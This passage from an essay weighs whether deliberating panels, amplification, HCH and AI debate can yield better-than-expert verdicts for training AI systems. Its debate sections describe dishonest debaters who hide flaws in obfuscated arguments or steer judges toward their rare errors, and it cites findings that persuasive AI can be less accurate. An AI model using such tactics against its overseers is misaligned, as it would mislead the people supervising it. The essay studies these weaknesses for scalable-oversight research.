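In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had groups of citizens discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and the others from conservative Colorado Springs. After the discussions, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. People also agreed more with the rest of their group, even when they gave their opinions anonymously.

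Psychologists call this *group polarization*. One explanation is that when most members of a group lean the same way, most of the new arguments they hear support that side. Agreement within the group is then weak evidence that its members have learned something. If a question has a right answer, two groups that start on opposite sides and move further apart can't both be getting closer to it. These were ordinary citizens discussing politics, though, and experts discussing a technical question may be better at spotting bad arguments.

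Groups also waste information that only one member has. In a "hidden profile" experiment, each member's facts favor a bad option, but the group's combined facts favor a good one. The group can find the good option only if members mention what the others don't know. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had full information, and they talked mainly about facts that everyone knew. A developer who wants to use pooled information should therefore define c\* as "every member has read everything that any member knows". Defining it as "the members discuss the question" might leave the shared error in place, or make the members surer of it.

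In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, months of discussion did not correct an error that specialists and superforecasters shared. The two groups disagreed about the dangers of AI, but both underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

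Discussion may also favor whoever argues best. Suppose a panel's majority is right 70% of the time on some class of yes-or-no questions. If discussion makes everyone adopt the more persuasive side, and that side is right only half the time, the panel's accuracy falls from 70% to 50%.

This becomes a practical concern if the idealized panel has AI help. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An AI with such skills could help a panel a lot if it argued only for true claims. But in an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and another team found that methods that made models more persuasive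 also tended to make their claims less accurate. If c\* includes a persuasive AI adviser, the idealized verdict may mostly reflect what the adviser argued for.

### Experts who want different things

Experts can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American doctors, published estimates of what happens to 1,000 women who have a mammogram every two years until age 74.

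| Screening starts at | Breast cancer deaths prevented | False alarms | Unnecessary biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 50 | 7 | 953 | 146 |
| Age 40 | 8 | 1,529 | 213 |

Starting at 40 prevents about one more death and causes 576 more false alarms and 67 more unnecessary biopsies. Two doctors might accept all of these figures and still recommend different ages, because they disagree about how many false alarms and unnecessary biopsies are acceptable to prevent one death. Discussion could help if one of them had forgotten about the biopsies, but otherwise there is no missing fact for the panel to find.

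In such a case the panel may not even have a single idealized verdict. Suppose a hospital can fund only one of three programs, and three committee members have finished thinking about it:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Screening | Vaccination | Home care |
| B | Vaccination | Home care | Screening |
| C | Home care | Screening | Vaccination |

On a three-member committee, two members prefer screening to vaccination, two prefer vaccination to home care, and two prefer home care to screening. If the committee votes on two programs first and then puts the winner against the third, the program left out of the first vote always wins. More time wouldn't change this, because each member already has a settled view. To predict the committee's verdict, an AI would have to predict who sets the order of the votes.

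Some of these disagreements have a factual part, and a developer could train a model on that part alone. For example, the model might predict the number of false alarms and leave the choice of age to the patient. It could also predict what each member would conclude and report the spread. Neither approach would show which member is right about how much a false alarm matters, if there is a right answer at all.

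### Panels of language models

Experimenters can run a discussion among language models thousands of times, which is impractical with human experts. They can also make every member of a panel identical, to see whether discussion still helps. Schneider and Schramm did this in their forecasting study. Groups of three models first made independent forecasts. Each model then read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and revised its own. The researchers measured error by log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the forecast probability of the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.693.

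| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | All have the same facts | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Each has different facts | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | All have the same facts | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Each has different facts | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

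Different models improved by about 4%, but copies of one model did not. The copies also had a chance to reconsider, so reconsidering alone probably doesn't explain the gain. But the evidence is weak. The researchers ran four tests without adjusting for the number of tests, and none of the results had a p-value below 0.0125, the threshold under a common adjustment.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found a clearer benefit. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar, reviewed scientific papers, looked for sabotage and forecast soccer results. The models exchanged short messages until they agreed or reached ten rounds. In all four tasks, a group's agreed answer was more accurate on average than the mean of its members' first answers. In the jar task, the squared error (on a logarithmic scale) fell by about 16%. Seeing one another's estimates without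 discussing them also helped, but less. In the two tasks where the team tested groups of three copies of the same model, discussion again added nothing.

The mixed groups still didn't beat a member that was systematically better than the others. Google's model alone was more accurate than the deliberating crowd on the jars and the soccer matches, and Anthropic's was more accurate on the papers. Anthropic's model was also ahead on sabotage, but not by enough to rule out chance. Training Google's model to predict the group's agreed answers on the jars would therefore have made it worse. But the best model changed from task to task, and the team argues that nobody could have known beforehand which one to trust. Discussion among different models is then a sensible choice for someone who can't identify the best one.

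Human panels may well also need members with different training, but even close colleagues differ far more than three copies of a model do. The models also adopted the group's view much more readily than people do. After discussing possible sabotage, they privately repeated the agreed rating in 417 of 447 cases, whereas months of argument and the prospect of a bonus hardly changed anyone's mind in the tournament on existential risk. So a protocol that works for one group might not work for the other, because models might agree too soon and people might not change their minds.

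The result about the best member may matter more for human panels as AI improves. Schneider and Schramm wrote in 2025 that human experts still forecast better than AI systems in a public tournament. Since then, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has reported that several AI systems probably match superforecasters on a standard set of questions. If a model becomes clearly better than the human panel, training it on the forecasts the panel makes after discussion would hold it back.

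### Why trained forecasters and Delphi panels do better

Other human groups have gained a lot from working together. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a forecasting tournament funded by the US government, in which researchers assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to work in teams. In the first year, the teams were on average 23% more accurate than the individuals.

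In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a question alone instead of discussing it openly. A coordinator sends them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, often with reasons, and they revise their own over a few rounds. Duggan and colleagues had their radiologists do something similar. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the evidence in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). The final answers were more accurate than the average of the experts' first answers in 12 of 16 comparisons, less accurate in two and about the same in two. Delphi did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about equally well in two.

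Open discussion can also improve estimates. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreeing on an answer in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

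Exchanging reasons can help even when two experts already agree. Suppose two doctors start at 50% on a diagnosis, and each reads a study that raises this to 70%. If they read the same study, they should stay at 70% after talking. If they read independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, the combined odds are 49 to 9, or 84%. The doctors need to share their reasons to tell which case applies, because both report 70% either way. *Tell Me Why* (2025) proves in a more general model that groups that share their reasons pool information faster and reach better final beliefs than groups that share only probabilities. It also proposes paying each expert according to how much their report improves a supervisor's forecasts, so an expert earns nothing for persuading the supervisor of something false.

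Whether a group gains seems to depend mainly on the questions it is asked. Good structure and skilled people don't fully explain the difference, since the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also had superforecasters, written reasons and cash rewards, and Tetlock helped to run it. In the government tournament, most questions resolved within months, so forecasters regularly found out that they had been wrong and could learn whose arguments to trust. Nobody who forecasts extinction by 2100 gets such feedback. The people who guessed the height of the Eiffel Tower got no feedback between rounds either, but they had different bits of knowledge and agreed on what would make an answer right.

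Discussion therefore seems to help when members know different things and can recognize a good reason, either because it is easy to check or because experience has taught them what good reasons look like. This is close to Laughlin's conditions for demonstrability, except that experience sometimes replaces proof. It also fits the looser reading of premise 2, which allows for trusted sources.

### Signs to look for beforehand

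The most direct test is to let the panel deliberate on some past questions whose answers are now known, but not to the panel. If deliberation corrects b wrong verdicts and spoils c right ones out of n, the gain is

(b − c) / n

Suppose the panel changes its verdict on 30 of 200 questions. If 25 changes are corrections and 5 are new errors, accuracy rises by ten percentage points, and a predictor has something to learn. If 16 are corrections and 14 are new errors, accuracy rises by only one point, which could easily be luck. The developer should also record confidence, because a panel can become much surer while its accuracy stays flat, as Oskamp's judges did.

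Many panels have no past questions with known answers, but the developer can still ask each expert privately what would change their mind. Discussion may help an expert who names a paper that a colleague has read. If the expert names an experiment that nobody has done, or an event in 2030, their answer will probably be the same after another week of discussion.

A developer can also ask the experts to give their verdicts again, this time assuming that their opponents are right about all the facts. If they still disagree, the dispute is probably about values, and the developer has to decide whose values the model should follow.

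A developer could also recruit two panels that lean in opposite directions and give both the same time and materials. If their views move closer together, the panels may be responding to the evidence, or both may be drawn to the same mistake. If their views move further apart, at least one panel's judgment is probably getting worse. The developer can then repeat the discussion with the most persuasive member arguing for the other side. If the panel's verdict changes with that member's position, a predictor would learn little from it except who is good at arguing.

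## Amplification and whether organized humans can exceed any single expert

The panels described so far gave every member the whole question. A group can also divide a question so that nobody has to handle all of it. No engineer could design every part of an airliner alone, but a company with thousands of engineers can. If people can organize themselves to reach answers that no expert would reach alone, a model that predicts the organization's answers could be far more accurate than any expert. Some of those answers might be impossible for any single person to check, which would be a problem for premise 3.

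### Building a better answerer out of a worse one

*Amplification* means building a stronger decision process out of many uses of a weaker one. Paul Christiano calls any rule for turning inputs into outputs a policy. Suppose policy A answers simple questions in about a second. A person gets a harder question and a time limit, and can consult A as often as they like. The amplified policy, A⁺, outputs the person's answer when the time is up.

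In Christiano's example, a person has 20 seconds to answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A can't answer this directly, so the person asks A how to quantify solubility. A replies that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks for the two amounts, and A gives 360 grams per liter for salt and 2 kilograms per liter for sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

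A⁺ has answered a question that A couldn't. The improvement came from the person, who knew which smaller questions to ask and how to combine the answers. But the person accepted both figures without checking them, so a large enough error in either would have made A⁺ wrong too.

A⁺ is slow because every answer takes a person's time and several calls to A. A developer can train a new model to produce A⁺'s answers quickly, then amplify the new model, and repeat. Each new model predicts an idealized verdict, which here is A⁺'s answer.

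### What amplification can reach

Christiano writes A ⪰ B if we would be at least as happy with policy A as with policy B in any situation likely to arise. A policy C is then *reachable* from A if either of these holds:

- A⁺ ⪰ C
- some policy B is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B

Every policy along the way must be one we can run efficiently, such as a neural network of a certain size. Ideally, every such policy would be reachable from ∅, the trivial policy that never gives an answer.

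An *obstruction* divides policies into a lower and a higher set, such that amplifying a policy from the lower set can never produce one as good as those in the higher set. For example, Christiano imagines a person whose brain contains a random function. You read the person a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and they tell you the function's value for that string. There is no other way to learn the value. An amplification procedure that lasts N seconds can therefore never obtain the value for a string of N + 1 digits, however many copies of the person take part.

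A more familiar case might be a psychiatrist whose best judgments come only after she has seen a patient every week for a year. A thousand copies of her with one day each might never produce such a judgment. Whether this matters depends on what information the copies can't reach. Nobody needs the random digits, but Christiano concedes that a system missing information about how to make accurate predictions may lose out to one that has it.

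He also describes where repeated amplification ends up. Let H be the behavior of a human over one day, with whatever tools they have apart from A. Amplifying ∅ gives a person working alone, because ∅ is no help. Amplifying again gives a person who can consult people working alone, and so on. Every policy in this sequence consists only of copies of H. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence approaches a limit, which Christiano calls Ω. If Ω can't do something, no amount of amplification will produce a policy that can.

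Christiano's hard case is a very good textbook on general relativity, written by people who have never encountered calculus and who each work for one day. It may be impossible to teach such a person relativity in a day. If so, Ω has to produce the book without any copy of H understanding its subject. The understanding would have to be spread over many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano calls this a hard problem and doesn't offer a solution.

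### Humans consulting HCH

Ω closely resembles an arrangement that Christiano calls *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, in an infinite tree.

Christiano offered HCH as the most precise specification he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it has plenty of problems. HCH develops the idea behind Arbital's "considered judgment", and both definitions specify an idealized verdict. Under HCH's conditions c\*, each person has limited time and unlimited help from people under the same conditions.

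The tree produces answers only if the questions get smaller, because if every Hugh passed his question on unchanged, nobody would do any work. A commenter, Vaniver, describes how Hugh might approach a mathematical conjecture. He can't prove it, but he sees that he could if he had three lemmas, so he passes each lemma to a copy of himself. The copies divide their lemmas further until someone can write down a proof directly, and then they pass the proofs back up the tree.

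Endless trees can also have more than one solution. Another commenter, cousin_it, suggested that HCH might return an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Every copy would then be imitating the others correctly. Christiano agreed that when the chain of questions never ends, the definition doesn't determine a single HCH, and somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

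cousin_it also asked what a finite tree could do if it had ten levels, one day per person and ten questions each. Christiano guessed that this was in the ballpark of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass around references to one another's work. He added that most people aren't so optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or roughly three million years of work. Even so, cousin_it doubted the guess, because one day isn't enough for a person to become fluent in calculus, and nobody in the tree gets a second day.

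### One long thinker or many short ones

Researchers have often treated HCH as a stand-in for one person thinking for a very long time. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, saw no reason to expect the two to be similar, since nobody in HCH thinks for long. He compared it to an infinite bureaucracy in which everyone thinks briefly and has underlings.

Ajeya Cotra, who also works on AI risk, explained the intuition with the example of choosing where to buy a house. With enough time, she would visit every neighborhood in every city she liked and compare them on features such as safety and price. With an army of clones, she could send one to check each feature of each neighborhood. Other clones would combine the reports on each neighborhood, and others would compare neighborhoods two at a time. If there were 200 cities, 30 neighborhoods in each and 30 features to check, the first step would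 take 180,000 clones, but each would have only a small task.

Wentworth replied that this assumes problems factor, meaning that they split into parts that people can solve separately. Cotra agreed, and said that for alignment, people need to be able to split up the question of how good an AI's proposed action is. Rohin Shah said that the comparison with a long thinker didn't need to be literally true, and that it would be enough if a large team of non-experts could together match an expert's ability. Christiano said that HCH resembles a person thinking for a long time if all goes well, but that nobody knows whether it will. He also pointed out that "a human thinking for 10,000 years" has no clear meaning, and that HCH is one attempt to give it one.

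Everyone in this exchange accepted that HCH depends on being able to split problems into parts. Choosing a house splits well because each feature can be understood on its own. It is less clear that choosing a research direction does. A scientist who drops an unpromising idea after a year may be responding to many small disappointments that a colleague with one day and a summary would not have noticed.

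### People as parts of a machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed this objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He imagined agents who each run for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus to devise. The only way he could see was for the agents to carry out the steps of a program that none of them understood.

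Yudkowsky called the result a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces sensible replies without understanding Chinese. If the agents are in his position, their good judgment doesn't help, because they can't see what the whole system is doing. Christiano accepted that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful computation, and he planned to combine them only in ways that don't create one. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be split up, which experiments could test.

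Yudkowsky also argued that amplification works only if the thing being amplified could become very smart in the limit. Suppose a program plays Go better when it runs for longer, but stops improving after a while. Training a second program to predict the first one's later states will save time, but the second program won't play better than the first eventually would. Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected humans to eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each has only a short time.

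The discussion under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* narrowed the disagreement to how much time each person needs. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each could match one scientist working for a year. The commenter he was answering thought they could, since a newcomer might absorb the earlier work in a day or two and then add to it. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though their combined time would be about 190 years. Ten minutes isn't long enough to take in what the others have learned, so the scientists could only act as "human transistors".

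Christiano replied that a group can divide knowledge as well as work. One person might be responsible for one constraint on a theory and another for a second, while others refer to "the theory that satisfies both". People already do this to some extent, as when an engineer relies on a safety standard without knowing the reasoning behind it. But it is unclear how far this can go before the people are only following instructions.

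This matters for the argument about checkable answers because a large enough group of people following simple rules can carry out any computation, just as transistors can. In that sense, the ability of organized humans has no limit. But people who follow their rules correctly have verified only that they followed them. They may have no view on whether the program they are running gives right answers.

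### When a team knows everything a machine knows

*Universality* is the conjectured ability of a reasoning process to understand whatever any comparably complex computation has worked out. Christiano tries to make this precise in *Towards formalizing universality*, starting with a definition of what it means for one set of beliefs to dominate another.

Suppose a team of doctors gives a patient a 20% chance of having some disease, and an AI gives 70%. You hear both figures. If you still expect 20%, you think the doctors have already taken account of anything the AI may have noticed. If the AI's figure moves you to 40%, you think it may have picked up something that the doctors missed. The doctors' beliefs dominate the AI's, from your point of view, if you would side with the doctors on every question, whatever else you learned about the two sets of beliefs. In symbols, E₁ dominates E₂ if

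E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every reasonably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Here E stands for your own expectations, E₁ for the doctors' and E₂ for the AI's.

No fixed team could dominate every possible computation, because there are always bigger computations. So Christiano asks for a family of teams in which, for any computation C, a team with a budget only slightly larger than C's dominates whatever beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to C. If HCH had this property, the humans in the tree would have a way to work out anything useful that an AI of comparable size knew.

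The hard case is a computation that finds its methods by trial and error, such as a search through a huge number of programs for one that answers past questions correctly. That program is then used to answer new questions. If it deduces conclusions from axioms, a team can follow the deductions, see that the axioms explain the past answers, and adopt the axioms. But the program might work in a stranger way, as in Christiano's example, where it fills in a large table of numbers under certain mathematical constraints and reads tomorrow's stock forecast from one corner.

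The team can learn from the record that the number in the corner is reliable. The rest of the table may contain equally good information about the world, but the team has to find out what each entry refers to and whether to trust it. Christiano doesn't expect every good method to have a clear argument in its favor. He is fairly optimistic about a team keeping up with an AI that designs a better AI for reasons it could explain, and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

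The model that distinguished men's retinas from women's was a mild case of this. Its record showed it worked, but doctors needed further research to learn even part of what it had detected. A universal team would have to work out everything such a model had learned.

### What an error-free judge could decide

In amplification, a person has to think of the right smaller questions. A related method leaves this to two competing AIs. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which both AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave more true and useful information. The approach relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

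Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate over where the judge should go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, so the judge never sees a full list of each place's advantages. Each agent has an incentive to pick the line where the other is weakest.

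To find out what such a game could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a polynomial-time program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

| Help the judge gets | Questions the judge can answer correctly |
|---|---|
| None | P, the questions a polynomial-time program can answer alone |
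| One AI presents evidence | NP, the questions where a "yes" has evidence that such a program can check |
| One AI presents evidence and another replies once | Σ₂P, a wider class |
| Two AIs debate for polynomially many rounds | PSPACE, everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can go further than a single piece of evidence. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, where the true counts are 95 and 73. If her two numbers add up to 169, at least one is false, and Bob points to a false one. She divides that half in two, and so on. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it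 is prime. About 60 rounds would be enough for the primes up to a billion billion, although nobody could read through a list of those primes.

In theory, amplification can solve the same class of problems as debate, PSPACE. One can define PSPACE through games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or through recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to people passing smaller questions down a tree. Debate needs less depth for some questions. If the judge can compare any two places, two rounds are enough to find the best vacation, because one debater names a place and the other only has to name a better one if it exists. A tree of people who compare places in pairs needs more levels as the number of places grows.

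The prime-counting judge accepts a correct total after checking a few sums and one number. This is reasonable if we assume that Bob would have exposed any lie. The judge has verified one path through the argument and relies on the competition between the debaters for all the others.

### From ideal judges to human ones

Irving and colleagues present these results only as analogies. They expect debate to work above some threshold of judging ability but don't know whether humans are above it. The judge in the theorem is limited but never makes a mistake, while human judges tend to accept bad arguments for things they already believe.

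Even a small error rate can matter a lot in a debate. Suppose a full argument has a million basic steps and a human judge gets 99.99% of them right. The judge is still wrong on about 100 steps. The judge would look almost perfect if tested on randomly chosen steps, but a dishonest debater doesn't choose at random and may be able to steer the debate to one of those 100.

Judges may also lack the concepts needed to follow an expert's argument. Irving and colleagues imagine two agents who disagree about a line in a proof thousands of pages long. A judge who has never studied the subject may still see that the line follows from three others that both agents accept. This is possible because the proof is formal, but a lot of expert reasoning isn't. It may combine many weak pieces of evidence, or use a method that the judge has no reason to trust yet. In the second case, the debater must first convince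 the judge that the method is sound, which may be impossible.

*AI safety via debate* also gives the debaters unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises the related objection that the theorem does not show that humans could supervise AI systems on every problem in PSPACE. A system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve problems that are intractable in general, probably because it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature. A theory of supervision should therefore cover what a model has learned from data, as well as what it can compute. This is close to Christiano's hard case, since a learned regularity may work even if nobody can argue for it step by step.

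### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people at OpenAI, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that the honest debater couldn't find the mistake in it, despite knowing there was one. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers.

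In 1876 Lucas proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, without finding its factors. If a dishonest Alice had claimed at the time that it was prime, she could have divided the possible factors into ten ranges and claimed that none contained one. Bob, having read Lucas, would have known that at least one of the ten claims was false. But to win he would have had to say which, and until Cole found the factors in 1903, he could only have guessed. A computer can factor this number easily today, but Bob would still be in the same position with a suitably chosen 600-digit number.

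The problem undermines the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Neither Alice nor Bob knows where the flaw in her argument is. If the judge rules for Alice whenever Bob fails to find a flaw, she can win with false claims, but if the judge rules against her in those cases, she will also lose with some true claims whose supporting steps Bob can't assess.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's task. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose exactly one of her ten claims is false and neither knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten points and she gains little. This doesn't rescue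 her argument either, because Bob's estimates already imply that one of the claims is false.

They prove that an honest Alice can win if she can divide her claim into parts that she knows the answers to, as long as the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors in those parts. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even when she hides the flaw, using an amount of computation comparable to hers. However, the computation needed grows very fast with the number of parts, so each claim has to split into only a few. The first version of the main theorem defined sensitivity incorrectly, and three of the authors found and corrected the error in the July 2026 version.

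*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the game and strengthens the guarantee. Its example is a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 do but the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be incorrect or not support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 do, a single bad paper would overturn the claim, and Bob's chance may be only one in 50. The rules let Bob win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

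If Alice isn't so careless, Bob picks one of the smaller claims, Alice divides it further, and a human judges the last one. With three levels and a one-in-four chance at each, Bob has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a lie in a single debate. Repeating the debate about 190 times would give a 95% chance of catching it, while checking everything would mean judging 99³, or 970,299, claims. Honesty is now the best strategy for both debaters on each question, not only on average.

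Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which can be consulted but not inspected. And the method helps little with arguments where every step is essential. A single bad step ruins a 1,000-step proof, and Bob has only a one in 1,000 chance of finding it by guessing. Li and colleagues consider it reasonable to distrust such fragile arguments when each step depends on an imprecise human judgment. The method therefore suits questions with a lot of overlapping evidence. But all of these guarantees still assume that the final human judgment is correct. If most of the 66 papers share a flaw that the judge doesn't recognize, Alice can argue honestly and still win with a false conclusion.

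### What the experiments show

The earliest tests used programs in place of people. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, trained models on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The models learned from a simple procedure that split each problem into easier ones and combined the models' own answers, without ever seeing correct answers to the full problems. They solved the tasks about as well as models that had seen the correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. This shows the training loop can work when a correct way of splitting the problem is available.

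Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two competing agents chose those pixels, each trying to get the judge to pick a different digit. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The agents couldn't misreport a pixel's color, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

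Ought tested whether people can split up tasks that aren't algorithmic. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes Ought's idea of *factored cognition*, in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought reported an experiment with short, structured arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Together they could pick out some bad arguments, because arguments for false claims tended to contain an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps, whereas HCH would need arguments with far more.

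Experiments with debate on reading comprehension gave mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people hard questions about long stories, with arguments for the competing answers. The arguments didn't help them answer more accurately, whether there was one round or two. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used longer debates, in which human debaters quoted passages and judges could ask questions. Judges who hadn't read the story chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges stated probabilities instead of picking a winner, so they could express doubt when a debate was confusing.

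More recently, a method resembling debate has helped train models in mathematics. Li and colleagues point to work by Shao and colleagues (2025), in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. The resulting system, DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very difficult exam for undergraduates. Models can therefore learn a lot from checking one another's work, at least where experts largely agree on what counts as a mistake.

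None of these experiments could have shown amplification going beyond what people can verify. To score a debate about a story, the researchers need to know the right answer, and the judges could have found it by reading the story. The experiments imitate a gap in ability by hiding information from people. This is a sensible way to test the procedure, but it may be easier to help a judge who hasn't seen the text than one who lacks the concepts needed to understand it.

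### Verification in pieces

Amplification doesn't affect premise 1. A flawless predictor of HCH is exactly as accurate as HCH, and Christiano notes that a version of HCH built from a real prediction algorithm can't be more capable than that algorithm. Amplification does change how much the better conditions in c\* may include. Three million years of organized work could correct far more mistakes than an extra week, so the idealized ceiling could be far above the panel's.

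Whether premise 3 holds depends on who has to do the verifying. Suppose the people who know no calculus did manage to write the relativity textbook. If an answer is verifiable only when some individual could recognize it as right, the tree has produced something its members can't verify, and the premise is false for them. But if each step only has to pass someone who can judge it, the members verified the book as they wrote it. The second standard seems more natural, since we accept that an airliner has been checked even though no individual has checked all of it. On that standard, amplification restates the argument, with the checking divided among many people.

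When the checking is divided up, "eventually" has to be read loosely, because nobody will ever check all the steps behind a count of the primes up to a billion billion. In a debate, the judge checks one step and relies on the other debater to have found any lie, and the obfuscated arguments problem shows how that can fail. The judge is then partly trusting a procedure, much as a mathematician trusts the program that checks Lean proofs.

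The textbook would be a counterexample only if the people in the tree had written it by running a program that none of them understood. Their only grounds for believing the book would then be the program's record on other questions, which counts as verification only in the looser sense that includes track records. An AI that found the same program by trial and error would have the same grounds and would not need the three million years.

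Organization also doesn't correct an error that everybody in the tree shares. If the practitioners who judged A/B tests had divided each web page into its headline, colors and buttons and given each part to a different copy of themselves, all the copies would have applied the same folk theory about what visitors like. Their combined verdict would probably have been more consistent than the original one, but there is no reason to think it would have been more accurate than a coin toss.

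## Predicting deliberation longer than any observed

No tree of people has ever worked on a question for three million years, so no developer can train a model on the answers it would give. More modest idealizations have the same problem. If the longest discussion on record lasted 100 hours, there are no examples of what the panel would conclude after 10,000 hours on which to train a model. Premise 1 puts an upper limit on the predictor's accuracy, but a predictor never trained on idealized verdicts may fall far below that limit.

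### What the record leaves open

Evans and colleagues write h(q, u, t) for person u's judgment about question q after deliberating for time t, and u can also be a panel. Suppose a developer has judgments on many questions, but none that took longer than time T. Any function that fits these judgments would fit them equally well if its values after T were different, so the judgments don't determine the verdict at 10T, or even a day after T. The developer has to assume something about how judgments change with more deliberation, and can check that assumption only up to T.

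Suppose a panel is right 60% of the time after one hour per question, 66% after 10 hours and 70% after 100 hours. Three simple curves fit these figures.

| Hours per question | Recorded accuracy | Straight line | Each gain a third smaller | Each gain two points smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1,000 | None | 75% | 73% | 72% |
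| 10,000 | None | 80% | 74% | 72% |
| 100,000 | None | 85% | 76% | 70% |

The straight line adds five points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in time and misses the recorded figures by less than a point. A curve whose gains shrink by a third with each tenfold increase fits the figures exactly and never passes 78%. A curve whose gains shrink by two points each time also fits exactly, but on that curve the panel's accuracy eventually falls. A real panel might also get worse if long discussions favored whoever argued best.

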